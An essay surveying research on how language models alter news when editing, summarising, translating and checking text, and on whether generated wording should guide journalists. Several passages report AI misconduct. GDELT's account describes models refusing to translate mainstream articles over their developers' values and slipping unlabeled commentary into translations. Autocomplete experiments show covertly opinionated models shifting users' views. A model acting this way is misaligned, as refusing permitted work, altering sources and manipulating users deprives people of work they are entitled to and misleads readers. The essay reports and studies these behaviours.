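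*How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) is the closest test of an ordinary editing job on news. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as an editor at a publishing company and gave it 11 human-written articles. Six people rated bias in the originals and the edited versions on scales from −3 to 3, without knowing which were which. The edits rarely introduced new bias. Ratings shifted by an average of 0.31 points for racial bias and 0.17 for gender bias, both towards more favourable treatment of the groups concerned, and by almost zero for political bias.

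Left-leaning articles typically moved about 0.7 points to the right after editing, and right-leaning articles moved about as far to the left. Some of this could be chance. Most of the shifts were not statistically significant, and an article that gets an extreme score from a few readers will often get a milder one next time, even if nobody edits it. The raters also scored the edited articles 0.30 points more factual than the originals, although GPT-4o had only the articles to work from. Apparently, a doubtful claim can look better founded when a model improves its phrasing.

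### What a summary leaves out

Shortening an article means choosing what to keep, so some change of emphasis is unavoidable. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which each summary reduces a BBC News article to about one sentence. In one example, the human-written summary reports, citing a study, that shops in South Africa have sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary says the country has been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals".

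The model's summary conveys how serious the matter is but leaves out what was in the burgers and who discovered it. The only factual claim left is true of all meat. Pastorino and Moosavi call a summary "framed" if it presents the story through a recognisable interpretation, whether by selecting details, using loaded wording or assigning responsibility.

They applied this definition to 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. Three GPT models voted on each summary, and experts checked 320 of them. The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct their estimates:

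framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled "framed" + 0.163 × share labelled "not framed"

If the models labelled half of a system's summaries "framed", for example, its corrected rate would be about 47 percent.

The human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Many of the larger models exceeded both rates, and nearly all of them exceeded the one for politics. A newsroom would not get unframed summaries by giving the work back to its staff, so only the models' additional framing needs explaining.

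The 27 systems are also old. Their summaries come from two collections that other researchers published in 2024, and the systems range from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and LLaMA. The smallest systems often scored below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much interpretation. The results show that framing can increase when a model summarises news, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with the models newsrooms use today.

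### What "make it neutral" does

An editor who notices a slant may ask a model to remove it. When Liu's three models tried this, they left most of the recorded edits in place. Liu measured their success by the intervention reversal rate:

intervention reversal rate = number of reversed edits ÷ number of injected edits

The three models had a reversal rate of about 0.05, which means that if ten articles each contained six added evaluative words, a model would remove or neutralise about three of the 60. Their score of 0.84 for keeping the facts came from a program that matched words and numbers against a list of six to ten facts per article. A correct fact in unfamiliar words could fail to match, so the score doesn't mean that 16 percent of the facts were wrong.

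The rate was only slightly higher after a correct diagnosis of the slant (0.071) than after a wrong or incomplete one (0.049). In one case, DeepSeek's model correctly identified that the order of information favoured the person in the story, but kept that order in its rewrite.

The models were least successful at undoing framing by order, reversing only 1.2 to 3.8 percent of these edits, compared with 4.1 to 7.8 percent of the edits to evaluative words. A plausible reason is that a slanted order contains no slanted word to replace. In the riot report that opens with the injured officers, a model could neutralise every adjective and still leave the dead protester until the end. The models reversed strong slants more often than weak ones, but even at the highest strength no model reversed more than 8.5 percent of the edits.

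A request to "make it neutral" also leaves the meaning of "neutral" up to the model, and an article can have many fair versions. A more specific instruction, such as "report the death in the first paragraph", leaves less open to interpretation, and the editor can see immediately whether the model followed it.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by removing a slant and taking information with it. In *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues, 2024), news editors assessed rewrites of 50 biased sentences from American news. The prompt told ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to remove subjective language without changing the meaning. The researchers compared them with T5, a smaller model that they had trained on corrections by Wikipedia editors. The table shows how often each system got the top mark:

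| System | Bias removed | Facts kept | Author's style kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on Wikipedia edits | 34% | 78% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 86% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 24% | 8% |

T5 kept far more of the facts and the style, but it often left the bias in place too, and fewer than half of its sentences were fully grammatical. The chat models usually removed the bias but also made other changes. One original sentence said that state and local officials had "blind-sided" the Trump administration by accepting refugees. GPT-4's version said only that most officials had chosen to accept them. "Blind-sided" is a loaded word, but it also conveys that the administration was surprised, which the rewrite left out.

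Some additions were correct. Llama 2 changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens", a title the source did not give, but a newsroom would still have to check it. The models date from 2023 and the sample is small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The "blind-sided" example still shows why a model or a human editor cannot always separate loaded wording from facts.

### Changes of tone in translation

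Translation is a form of rewriting that readers often can't check against the source. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, describes problems it had when it tried language models as translators in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*. The models sometimes changed "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies", which could make a hostile speaker sound neutral in a speech attacking Biden. Some models made more extreme changes, turning Kremlin statements into praise for the Ukrainian government.

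Some models also added their own comments to translations. For example, GDELT says that when translating a Russian government statement about removing "Nazis" from Ukraine, a model might add that the claim is false and serves to justify the invasion. The comment may be right, but if it appears unlabeled in the translation, a reader or a search program could take it for an admission by the Russian government. Other models refused to translate mainstream news articles on the grounds that the story conflicted with their developer's values. GDELT calls these problems frequent or routine but gives no counts.

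Research on other kinds of text suggests that smaller shifts are common. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) found in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* that human and machine translators both bring emotional wording closer to what is usual in the target language. Only machine translation narrowed the vocabulary, especially for words about knowledge and certainty. In news, this could blur the difference between "reportedly" and "apparently", which indicate different things about a claim's source.

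*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) compared a language model, TowerPlus, with NLLB, a dedicated translation system. Both introduced modest but systematic changes of emotion into Italian science fiction. Their results were fairly close for calm passages but diverged for highly emotional ones. If the same is true of news, the tone is most at risk in reports of violence and grief, but nobody seems to have done a comparable study of news.

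### When another model checks the rewrite

A newsroom that rewrites hundreds of texts a day might use a second model to check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. In an early test, Schlicht and colleagues had their chat models grade the same rewrites as the human editors, and the agreement was close to chance. The models gave top marks for preserving facts where the editors gave low ones.

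Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested newer models on a narrower problem, changes in how strongly a text states a claim. One passage said that a mineral sample held "roughly" 1.5 percent water. If the true value is 1.49 percent, changing "roughly" to "exactly" turns a true sentence into a false one. The study is aimed at scientific editing, and its 80 English passages come from a public competition data set and are neither news reports nor published papers.

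Kaliutau planted one such change in each passage. Of the 80 changes, 40 concerned possibility or necessity (such as "may" becoming "will"), 29 concerned frequency or quantity, and 11 concerned precision. In one version, the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In another, the model Gemma reworded all the other sentences but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four judge models then had to say whether each version preserved the meaning of the source. The correct answer was always no, but they often approved the change:

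| Judge model | Only the claim changed | Rest of passage also reworded | Reworded, judge given checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

On passages where both judgments were available, rewording raised the rate of false approvals by between 23.3 and 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. When most of the wording differs, a judge may compare the general message of the two texts and give less weight to a single qualifier. But a judge can also detect the change and still approve the passage. In one case, the source said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek described this as a minor shift and approved the reworded passage.

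The judges' checklist covered factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causation. It reduced false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points on the same reworded passages, and DeepSeek now rejected the passage with "always". This remedy is unusually easy to apply. A newsroom could add attribution and legal status to the list, so that a checker would look for changes such as "police suspect" becoming "police say".

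Stricter checking may also block good rewrites. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which the only change was a heading. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads judges to reject complete, faithful paraphrases. An editor would want to know this before relying on it.

Gemma was instructed to keep every claim and qualification, but 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed showed a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of new phrasing. The extra changes also gave the judges more reasons to reject the passages, which makes the rise in approvals more worrying.

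Small changes in how certain a claim sounds can spread through news coverage. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues on press coverage of health research. When a university press release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did so too, compared with 18 percent when the release was accurate. Those writers were human, but the finding suggests that journalists will often repeat an exaggerated claim, whether a person or a model exaggerated it.

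### Where the shifts come from

The instruction is the best-supported cause, because researchers have varied it while keeping the text and the model the same. In the essay experiment, adding the expert's comments to a grammar request roughly tripled the shift for Gemini and GPT-5 mini. This shows that a writer can reduce the overall amount of change by asking for less, but it doesn't explain why a model makes a particular change, such as swapping benefits and drawbacks.

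Summaries also differ from their sources because a whole article can't fit into one sentence, but that doesn't explain why a model's choices differ from a journalist's. Training on relevant examples seems to affect those choices. Pastorino and Moosavi found that systems with additional training on BBC summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 points lower than the same systems without it, and the training may have taught them the restrained style of the BBC's own summaries. The comparison is a good indication that training matters, although it covers only old systems and one kind of text.

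Explanations based on training with human feedback are still conjecture. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training a model to please people in general, rather than a particular writer, may teach it to produce text that most readers find convincing. That could explain why the revised essays had both more emotional words and more statistical arguments. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training favours centrist language, noting that Grok 4, which expressed political leanings most strongly, comes from a company that tries to avoid excessive refusals. But Grok differs from the other models in many other ways, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that safety training strongly shapes political framing.

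Another possible cause is political bias in the text that models learn from in pre-training, or in the rewards they receive later. Yoo and Shin suggest that this bias leads models to take sides, but acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear. Their explanation is in some tension with the one from safety training, since similar stages of training are supposed to make one set of texts more neutral and another more partisan. Both effects could be real, for different tasks. To find out, researchers would need to give the same articles and instructions to versions of one model from before and after each stage of its training, and see when the changes appear. Developers are best placed to do this, because outsiders usually have access only to the finished model.

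## Should a generated viewpoint tell anyone how to write?

Language models can reverse quotations and invent victims when they rewrite news, which is a practical reason not to let them correct reporters. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* goes further and rejects any use of generated versions to "tell someone how to write", which would apply even to a model that never made such mistakes. The paper doesn't argue for this at length, but several arguments could support it, some much better than others.

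### The tension inside the femicide paper

The researchers start from a 2018 Italian report in which 56.8 percent of boys and 38.8 percent of girls believed that a woman is at least partly responsible for the violence she suffers. "If we want social stereotypes to be challenged", they write, the language used to describe such violence is an excellent place to start. Anyone who hopes to weaken a stereotype by rewording sentences must think some sentences are worse than others. Yet the researchers put "true" and "better" in quotation marks in their ethics statement and warn against prescribing anything.

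The two passages conflict less than they seem to. The full warning is that nobody should see generated versions as "necessarily" true or better. An editor can consistently think "Husband kills wife" is a better headline than "Her love for him became fatal" and still deny that a headline is better because a model wrote it. The "if" in the introduction also leaves readers to decide whether they share the aim.

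Still, this reasoning supports only part of the ban. If some generated headlines are better, it is not obvious why an editor should never tell a reporter to use one.

### What a blame score can justify

Suppose a newsroom wants to choose between two headlines by their scores for perceived blame. Its reasoning would have to run roughly like this:

1. Readers see the killer as more responsible in headline B than in headline A.
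2. A report should make the killer seem as responsible as possible.
3. So the reporter should use headline B.

The study's measurements support only step 1. Step 2 is a judgement about what journalism is for, and no number of reader ratings could establish it. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

Step 2 as written is also false, because it would favour even adding that the killer had no right to live, as some models did. A more defensible premise is that a report should make the killer seem as responsible as the established facts show him to be. Few editors would dispute that, but it means a higher score is an improvement only if the old headline understated his responsibility, and the program that calculates the score has no information about what he did.

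Some of the human-written headlines in the study are sensational. For the woman found dead at home whose partner was under suspicion, the paired high-blame headline, from a real news report, begins "Woman massacred at home". This wording makes the crime seem graver, but Italian journalists' own professional rules discourage such sensationalism, and a newsroom that simply maximised the score could end up with more of it.

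Measurements can guide writing once people have settled on an aim. A newspaper that wants to reach readers with little schooling has good reason to consult a readability formula, even though the formula doesn't establish that newspapers should write simply. Likewise, an editor who wants to avoid obscuring a killer's role has good reason to care that passive sentences drew half as much attention to him as active ones. A score doesn't supply the aim, which is a serious objection to treating it as a verdict but only a weak objection to using it as evidence.

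In the femicide study, the researchers chose the aim. They trained a copy of mBART to lower blame, and a killer's publicist with the opposite aim could have used it. Nobody asked the survey participants how the press should write about femicide.

Every rule of writing comes from somebody, so the fact that particular people chose this one is a weak objection. It matters more whether the writers who have to follow a rule had a say in it and can read and dispute it.

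### Rules that journalists made for themselves

Italian journalists have accepted detailed instructions on how to write about violence against women. FNSI's *Manifesto delle giornaliste e dei giornalisti* (2017), better known as the Venice Manifesto, commits its signatories to using "the specific term 'femminicidio'" for crimes committed against women because they are women. They also agree to avoid "misleading terms" such as "love", "raptus" (a sudden fit of violence), "madness", "jealousy" and "passion" for crimes that stem from a will to possess and destroy, so "Her love for him became fatal" would break the rules. They must not suggest excuses for a killer, "even involuntarily", by attributing the violence to job loss, money troubles, depression or infidelity.

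The equality committee of FNSI, the national federation of Italian journalists' unions, promoted the Manifesto of Venice together with the union of journalists at the broadcaster RAI, the Veneto journalists' union and GiULiA, an association of women journalists. About 800 journalists signed it, including editors of national newspapers, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Manifesto of Venice against gender-based violence* (2017). Blitz Quotidiano's *Giornata contro la violenza sulle donne, il Manifesto di Venezia* describes it as a personal commitment, not a code of professional conduct. A journalist who disagreed could decline to sign.

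The Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, has since gone further. Its national council approved a new code of conduct in December 2024, which took effect on 1 June 2025. VareseNews (2025) reports that the code condenses the earlier charters into 40 articles. Cosci's presentation for journalists, *Il racconto della violenza alle donne nei media*, reproduces Article 13, on respect for gender differences. In cases of femicide, violence or harassment, a journalist must not use expressions, terms or images that "diminish the gravity of the act or blame the victim". Cosci notes that the reference to blaming the victim is new. It responds to reports that attribute a crime to the victim's behaviour, along the lines of "she asked for it".

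These rules supply the premise that a blame score lacks. FNSI, which supports them, argues in a report on press coverage that writing that a woman "died" instead of "was murdered" can change how readers perceive the event. The federation also checked 3,671 articles against the Manifesto and the earlier version of Article 13. It found that coverage still tilted against victims, though less than in recent years, and that "tragedy" remained a common word for a femicide. The rules may have contributed to the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that.

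Italy is not unusual. In 2024, the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality issued recommendations for training journalists to report on gender-based violence. In 2013, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, told its journalists to stop calling people "illegal immigrants". Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires contributors to represent significant published views fairly and in proportion. Writers routinely work under such prescriptions, and a general objection to telling people how to write would apply to all of them. Any problem with prescriptive use must therefore lie in the generated text.

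A rule adopted by people can also be a bad guide in a particular case. If a court finds that a man who killed his wife was severely depressed, leaving this out could mislead readers, and the Manifesto includes the duty to respect "the substantial truth of the facts". Following a rule can also lead to a different sentence than following a score. In its text, FNSI asks journalists not to tell every femicide from the culprit's point of view, and to start from the person who suffered the violence. "Woman murdered by husband" starts from her, at least grammatically, while "Man murders wife", the version favored in the femicide study, starts from him. Both choices are reasonable, but a newsroom that wants to emphasize the killer's responsibility and the victim's life has to decide which takes priority in a short headline.

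### When software applies a human rule

A simple checker could flag the words that the Manifesto lists as misleading. If "raptus" appeared in a story about a killing, the checker would underline it and display the relevant clause. The objections to a researcher's blame score don't apply to this checker, because journalists have chosen its aim and published it, and a reporter who objects knows whom to argue with.

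A checker could still make a report inaccurate. Suppose a defence lawyer tells the court that the accused acted in a raptus. The reporter can quote this without endorsing it. If a checker underlines the word, the reporter loses a few seconds, but if it replaces the word, it falsifies the quotation. This would come up often, since FNSI found strong gender stereotypes in the language of judges and lawyers, which news reports repeat.

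Article 13 is much harder to automate because whether a passage blames the victim depends on context. To explain how a man found his former partner, a report might mention that she had agreed to meet him, and some readers will still take this to mean that she was careless. The article also requires journalists to weigh the public interest, which a list of words cannot do. Journalists have adopted the rule but not a language model's interpretation of it, so an editor who says that the software "enforces Article 13" is giving the model's judgements the rule's authority.

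A model that learns from examples makes the rule even harder to inspect. Schlicht and colleagues tested T5, which was trained on corrections by Wikipedia editors. The editors were following a published rule, but the model learned from the changes they made, including any mistakes and personal preferences, and nobody can read the rule it learned.

Software that applies a human rule can carry some of that rule's authority, to the extent that the rule determines the answer. Where the rule leaves room for judgement, a person needs to decide. The Italian code seems to reflect a similar view of AI in general. According to the Ordine dei Giornalisti's *Report 2025* (2025), it includes a passage on transparency and the central role of the journalist's control.

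### Reasons without commitments

A human editor who calls a sentence victim-blaming can explain why, listen to the reporter's reply, and either concede or hold the same view next week. A language model can also produce an explanation, often a sensible one, but the objection is that it isn't committed to the explanation. It will usually generate a case for the opposite wording too if asked.

Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, tested how people respond to such explanations. They gave a small model, Llama3-8B, a list of 14 frames for immigration news, such as "morality" and "security and defense". The model had to summarise a text, name at least two frames that might apply, compare them, and choose one. Ten people, mostly graduate students, then read ten texts. Each chose a frame before seeing the model's argument and could not change that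 first answer.

The participants often disagreed, choosing three to six different frames for each text. On average, they rated how much sense the model's arguments made at 3.9 out of 5. (The researchers report 4.1, but the ratings for the ten texts average 3.9.) Yet in a separate sample, with equal numbers of texts for each frame, the model's choice matched the existing label only 36 percent of the time. Some mismatches were reasonable alternative readings. Even so, a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the model has found the right frame.

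But the value of a reason doesn't depend on whether its source is committed to it. One text was about a GPS device meant to help migrants safely cross the border between Mexico and the United States, and the model generated an argument for a legal frame. One participant kept to an ethical reading because the main concern was saving lives. Another had also seen a moral issue, but began to think more about the legal consequences of handing out the device. Each ended up with a reason they could personally defend. The model's lack of commitment is therefore a good argument against obeying it, but a very weak one against considering its output.

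### One preference in many newsrooms

An editor who dislikes a particular word affects one newspaper, but if a hundred newsrooms treat the same model's rewrites as corrections, its usual wording becomes house style in all of them. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* expresses concern that "a handful of large US-based companies" control the best models, though it doesn't connect this with uniform wording. An experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which essays moved in a common direction when models revised them, suggests what such uniformity might look like.

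In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) write, citing other scholars, that developers' efforts to reduce bias tend to make models excessively neutral, and that models aiming at a "view from nowhere" often treat non-Western and marginalised perspectives as inferior. Their own experiment did not measure either effect.

News agencies and stylebooks made newspapers more alike long before language models existed. Uniformity is also sometimes harmless. If every newspaper stopped printing headlines like "Her love for him became fatal", the range of views in the press would narrow slightly, but readers would be no worse off. The argument against uniformity is strongest where reasonable people disagree about the wording, for example over whether to call a killing by the state an "execution".

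People can also resist a stylebook's choices more easily than a model's. When the Associated Press dropped "illegal immigrants", critics knew what had changed and could attack the decision, and newspapers could ignore it. A model's preference for "principal suspect" over "suspect" appears in no stylebook. A newsroom might discover it only by comparing many rewrites with the original articles, and the next version of the model might have a different preference.

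### "More balanced and trusted" language

Other researchers have been more confident about generated wording. In *ENTRUST*, Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) built a system to rewrite partisan or frightening arguments so that they sound more trustworthy but keep their literal meaning. They describe the results as the same argument in "more balanced and trusted language".

To build the training data, the researchers collected about 300,000 sentences in which users of an online debating forum gave reasons for their views. A program replaced some of the emotionally charged words with others that fitted the sentence but had different emotional associations. The researchers then trained a model called BART to recover the original sentences, labelling each one with the emotions associated with the missing words so that they could later have the model produce words associated with trust. For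 each new argument, they generated several versions and kept the one that another program scored as most likely to follow from the original.

The system had the effects its designers wanted, though the gain in trust was modest. On a scale from 1 to 5, paid raters gave the original partisan arguments 3.24 for trustworthiness and the system's rewrites 3.52. Rewrites by two people with experience of argumentation and journalism scored 3.71. In a separate set of arguments that appealed to fear or prejudice, the rating for fear fell from 3.36 to 2.39 after rewriting.

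Its best examples also show how "balanced" wording can take a side. One argument mentioned countries with "territorial claims" in the Arctic, which the system changed to "sovereign competence". The new phrase suggests an authority that already exists, not a claim that other countries can dispute. In another sentence, a memorandum justifying the American government's "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism became one justifying "extrajudicial execution". That phrase suggests killing without legal process, and the government would be unlikely to accept it as a description of its policy. Chakrabarty and colleagues present this change as evidence that the system adapts its wording to the context.

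Words associated with trust don't necessarily make a sentence trustworthy. A simpler system that preferred replacements with trusting associations lowered the average rating to 3.08, below that of the original arguments. Even when raters trust a sentence more, they may be wrong to. Reducing fear is sensible when the text is propaganda but dangerous when it is an accurate flood warning.

Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their work by distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, which hides information or forces people to accept a conclusion. They insist that anyone using the system should keep the check on literal meaning. But the Arctic sentence passed that check even though it left out that the rights were only claimed. In the femicide study, GPT-3 made a similar mistake when it described a suspect as the "principal suspect". Both sentences suited their purpose, but the researchers' aims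 and the raters' approval did not make them accurate. The only real answer to this objection is to check every version against the facts.

### Whether a neutral version exists

An editor who asks for a neutral version to avoid choosing a perspective assumes that one exists. To measure bias directly, researchers would need an unbiased article for comparison, and *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that one is generally unavailable. The paper describes a journalist who emphasises high inflation and leaves out high employment and rising wages. Everything in the article may be true. Adding the missing facts would make it fairer, but no formula determines how many sentences each fact deserves.

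Giving both sides equal space doesn't solve the problem. If the evidence strongly favours one side, equal treatment misrepresents the evidence, and this bias is hard to detect because it is "masquerading as neutrality". Readers can also object that an article should not have been neutral.

In 1972, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued that routines such as quoting both sides serve partly to protect journalists from criticism. In *The Elements of Journalism*, Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel write that objectivity was originally supposed to describe the journalist's method, not the journalist. For generated text, that standard is more useful than requiring a wording without any perspective. A newsroom can check whether someone verified each claim, attributed it correctly and sought a reply from anyone accused.

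Some versions of a news sentence are more slanted than others, even though there is no one neutral version. "Police hold man on suspicion of murdering his wife" still reflects a choice of which facts to include and in what order, but people who disagree about crime, marriage or the press could accept it as accurate. Few of them would accept "Her love for him became fatal" as accurate.

The Media Bias Detector collects prominent articles from major news sites several times a day. GPT-4o rates each article's tone and its alignment with Democrats or Republicans on scales from −5 to 5, and trained people regularly check samples. The first data set covers more than 140,000 articles published in 2024 by ten publishers that Americans read. The researchers reason that two people may agree that an article leans Republican but disagree about whether it should. They therefore compare publishers and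 track changes over time, and they refuse to give any article or publisher a "bias score".

Haider and colleagues found that headlines often lean more Republican than the articles beneath them. An editor who found this pattern at a particular newspaper could investigate whether the headline writers are exaggerating or the articles are burying the main point. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers acknowledge that the model and the human raters could share a bias.

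### One headline and three alternatives

Analytic use can be equally practical for a single story. Suppose a reporter has written the headline "Tragedy in Via Roma: woman dies after row with husband". The notes for the story say that someone stabbed a 34-year-old woman to death at home, that neighbours heard an argument beforehand, and that police have arrested her husband on suspicion of murder. The reporter asks a model for three alternatives and compares them with the original:

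| Headline | What it adds or suggests | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Tragedy in Via Roma: woman dies after row with husband" | That the row explains the death | The stabbing and the arrest |
| "Woman, 34, stabbed to death at home; husband arrested" | Her age, the stabbing and the arrest, all from the notes | The row, and what police suspect him of |
| "Husband stabs wife to death in Via Roma" | That he is guilty, as an established fact | The arrest, and that no court has tried him |
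| "Jealous husband held after wife's death" | A motive that isn't in the notes | The stabbing, and that the death was a killing |

The headline "Husband stabs wife to death" would probably get the highest score for blame, but it is also the one the reporter has least right to print on the day of an arrest. The phrase "jealous husband" is unsupported and also breaks the Venice Manifesto.

The comparison is still worth making because it shows that the original headline offers only a quarrel as an explanation for the woman's death. A quarrel involves two people, so the headline implies that she shared the blame, which the reporter may not have meant. After seeing this, the reporter might take "stabbed to death" from one alternative, add that police are holding the husband on suspicion of murder, and attribute the row to the neighbours further down the story. A colleague might decide to keep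 the row in the headline because the police have made it central to their case. The table helps both of them see what they are choosing, but it gives them no basis for deciding which omission is acceptable.

A generated alternative can influence writers even when they are free to ignore it. In the migration study, some participants reconsidered their reading after seeing the model's argument.

### How well models analyse framing

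Even a model used only to analyze news has to identify the framing correctly. Kunjar and colleagues compared models with human coders on news about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. Two of the researchers read 100 articles and recorded which of seven frames each contained, then discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again. The models did the same task with the same written definitions.

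The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters because most frames were absent from most articles, so two coders who usually answered "no" would often agree. Claude Sonnet 4.0, the best model in the test, matched the reference labels 87 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.63. The table gives this and several of the results for individual frames:

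| Frame | Humans, before discussion | Humans, after discussion | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and stigmatising name | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| All seven frames | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

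Human coders did better overall, but the comparison favours them. The reference labels were one coder's answers after the two coders had discussed them, and the human score measures how closely the other coder agreed with those labels. Before the discussion, the coders agreed with each other slightly less than Claude agreed with the reference labels. Their advantage came from comparing interpretations and settling on a shared one. The researchers tried to reproduce this by giving models feedback on their answers, but it didn't help much.

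The models did best on frames with a fairly definite subject, such as the debate over the name "monkeypox". They did worse where coders had to judge how a report treated sexual identity or trust in public institutions. Attributing blame in a femicide report is probably one of the harder cases too, although this study did not test it.

Much stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.0 came out in 2025, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. A model that matched the reference labels perfectly would be very useful for counting frames across thousands of articles, but in a dispute over one headline it would still reproduce a reading that two particular people had agreed on.

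## How suggestions influence writers who are free to refuse them

An editor can offer reporters a generated headline without requiring them to use it. This avoids the main objection to prescriptive use if the reporters decide for themselves. Several experiments have tested how independent such decisions are. Most participants were members of the public writing down their opinions, so the results may not fully apply to newsrooms.

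### Suggestions that appear while people write

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that an opinionated model can change both what people write about a public issue and what they then think about it. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided. For the others, GPT-3 suggested a continuation in grey text whenever they paused. They could accept it word by word, request another or keep typing.

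The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media was good for society when it assisted one group of writers, and bad when it assisted the other. The model tended to adopt a writer's position if the writer argued strongly for one side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant would probably promote a view less strongly.

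The researchers estimate that people who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. Critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the model. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the model most closely, but the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

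In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people who had written with the model favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written unaided. Few had noticed a slant. Only 30 percent of people whose own views differed from the model's suggestions said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 percent of people whose views matched them.

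Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published two further experiments, with 2,582 participants between them, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first had 1,485 people write about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote unaided. The roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words also shifted.

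Another group in this experiment wrote without autocomplete after reading a fixed list of the model's arguments. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information alone can't explain the shift. This is mildly encouraging for analytic use, where reading the alternatives is also separate from writing. But the comparison is loose, because participants weren't asked to criticise the list or compare it with a draft.

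In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. If someone answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", GPT-4 might add that it should, because it violates the American constitution. People who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the model's, while those who wrote unaided did not. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

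Neither experiment measured how long the change lasted or what caused it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall. The last explanation would best fit the people who accepted no suggestions.

### From producing ideas to judging them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what happens during writing. They gave 19 people the social media task with an opinionated assistant. Immediately afterwards, they interviewed each writer while replaying the session, pausing at important moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking.

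Most theories of writing assume that people search their memories for something to say and then find words for it. In these sessions, a suggestion often arrived before the writer had worked out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. They then changed some words or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept the suggested idea. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing".

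One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". This person judged the suggestions sincerely and could have refused any of them, but the model had been told to be critical, so it suggested few benefits of social media. A reporter covering a council budget could similarly accept a series of accurate sentences about waste and end up with an article that leaves out the new school the budget funds.

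The participants still felt in control, because they could always reject or edit the text. One denied having been influenced, because they had turned down some of the suggestions. A writer's sense of control is poor evidence that there was no influence, though whether unnoticed influence reduces a writer's responsibility is a separate question.

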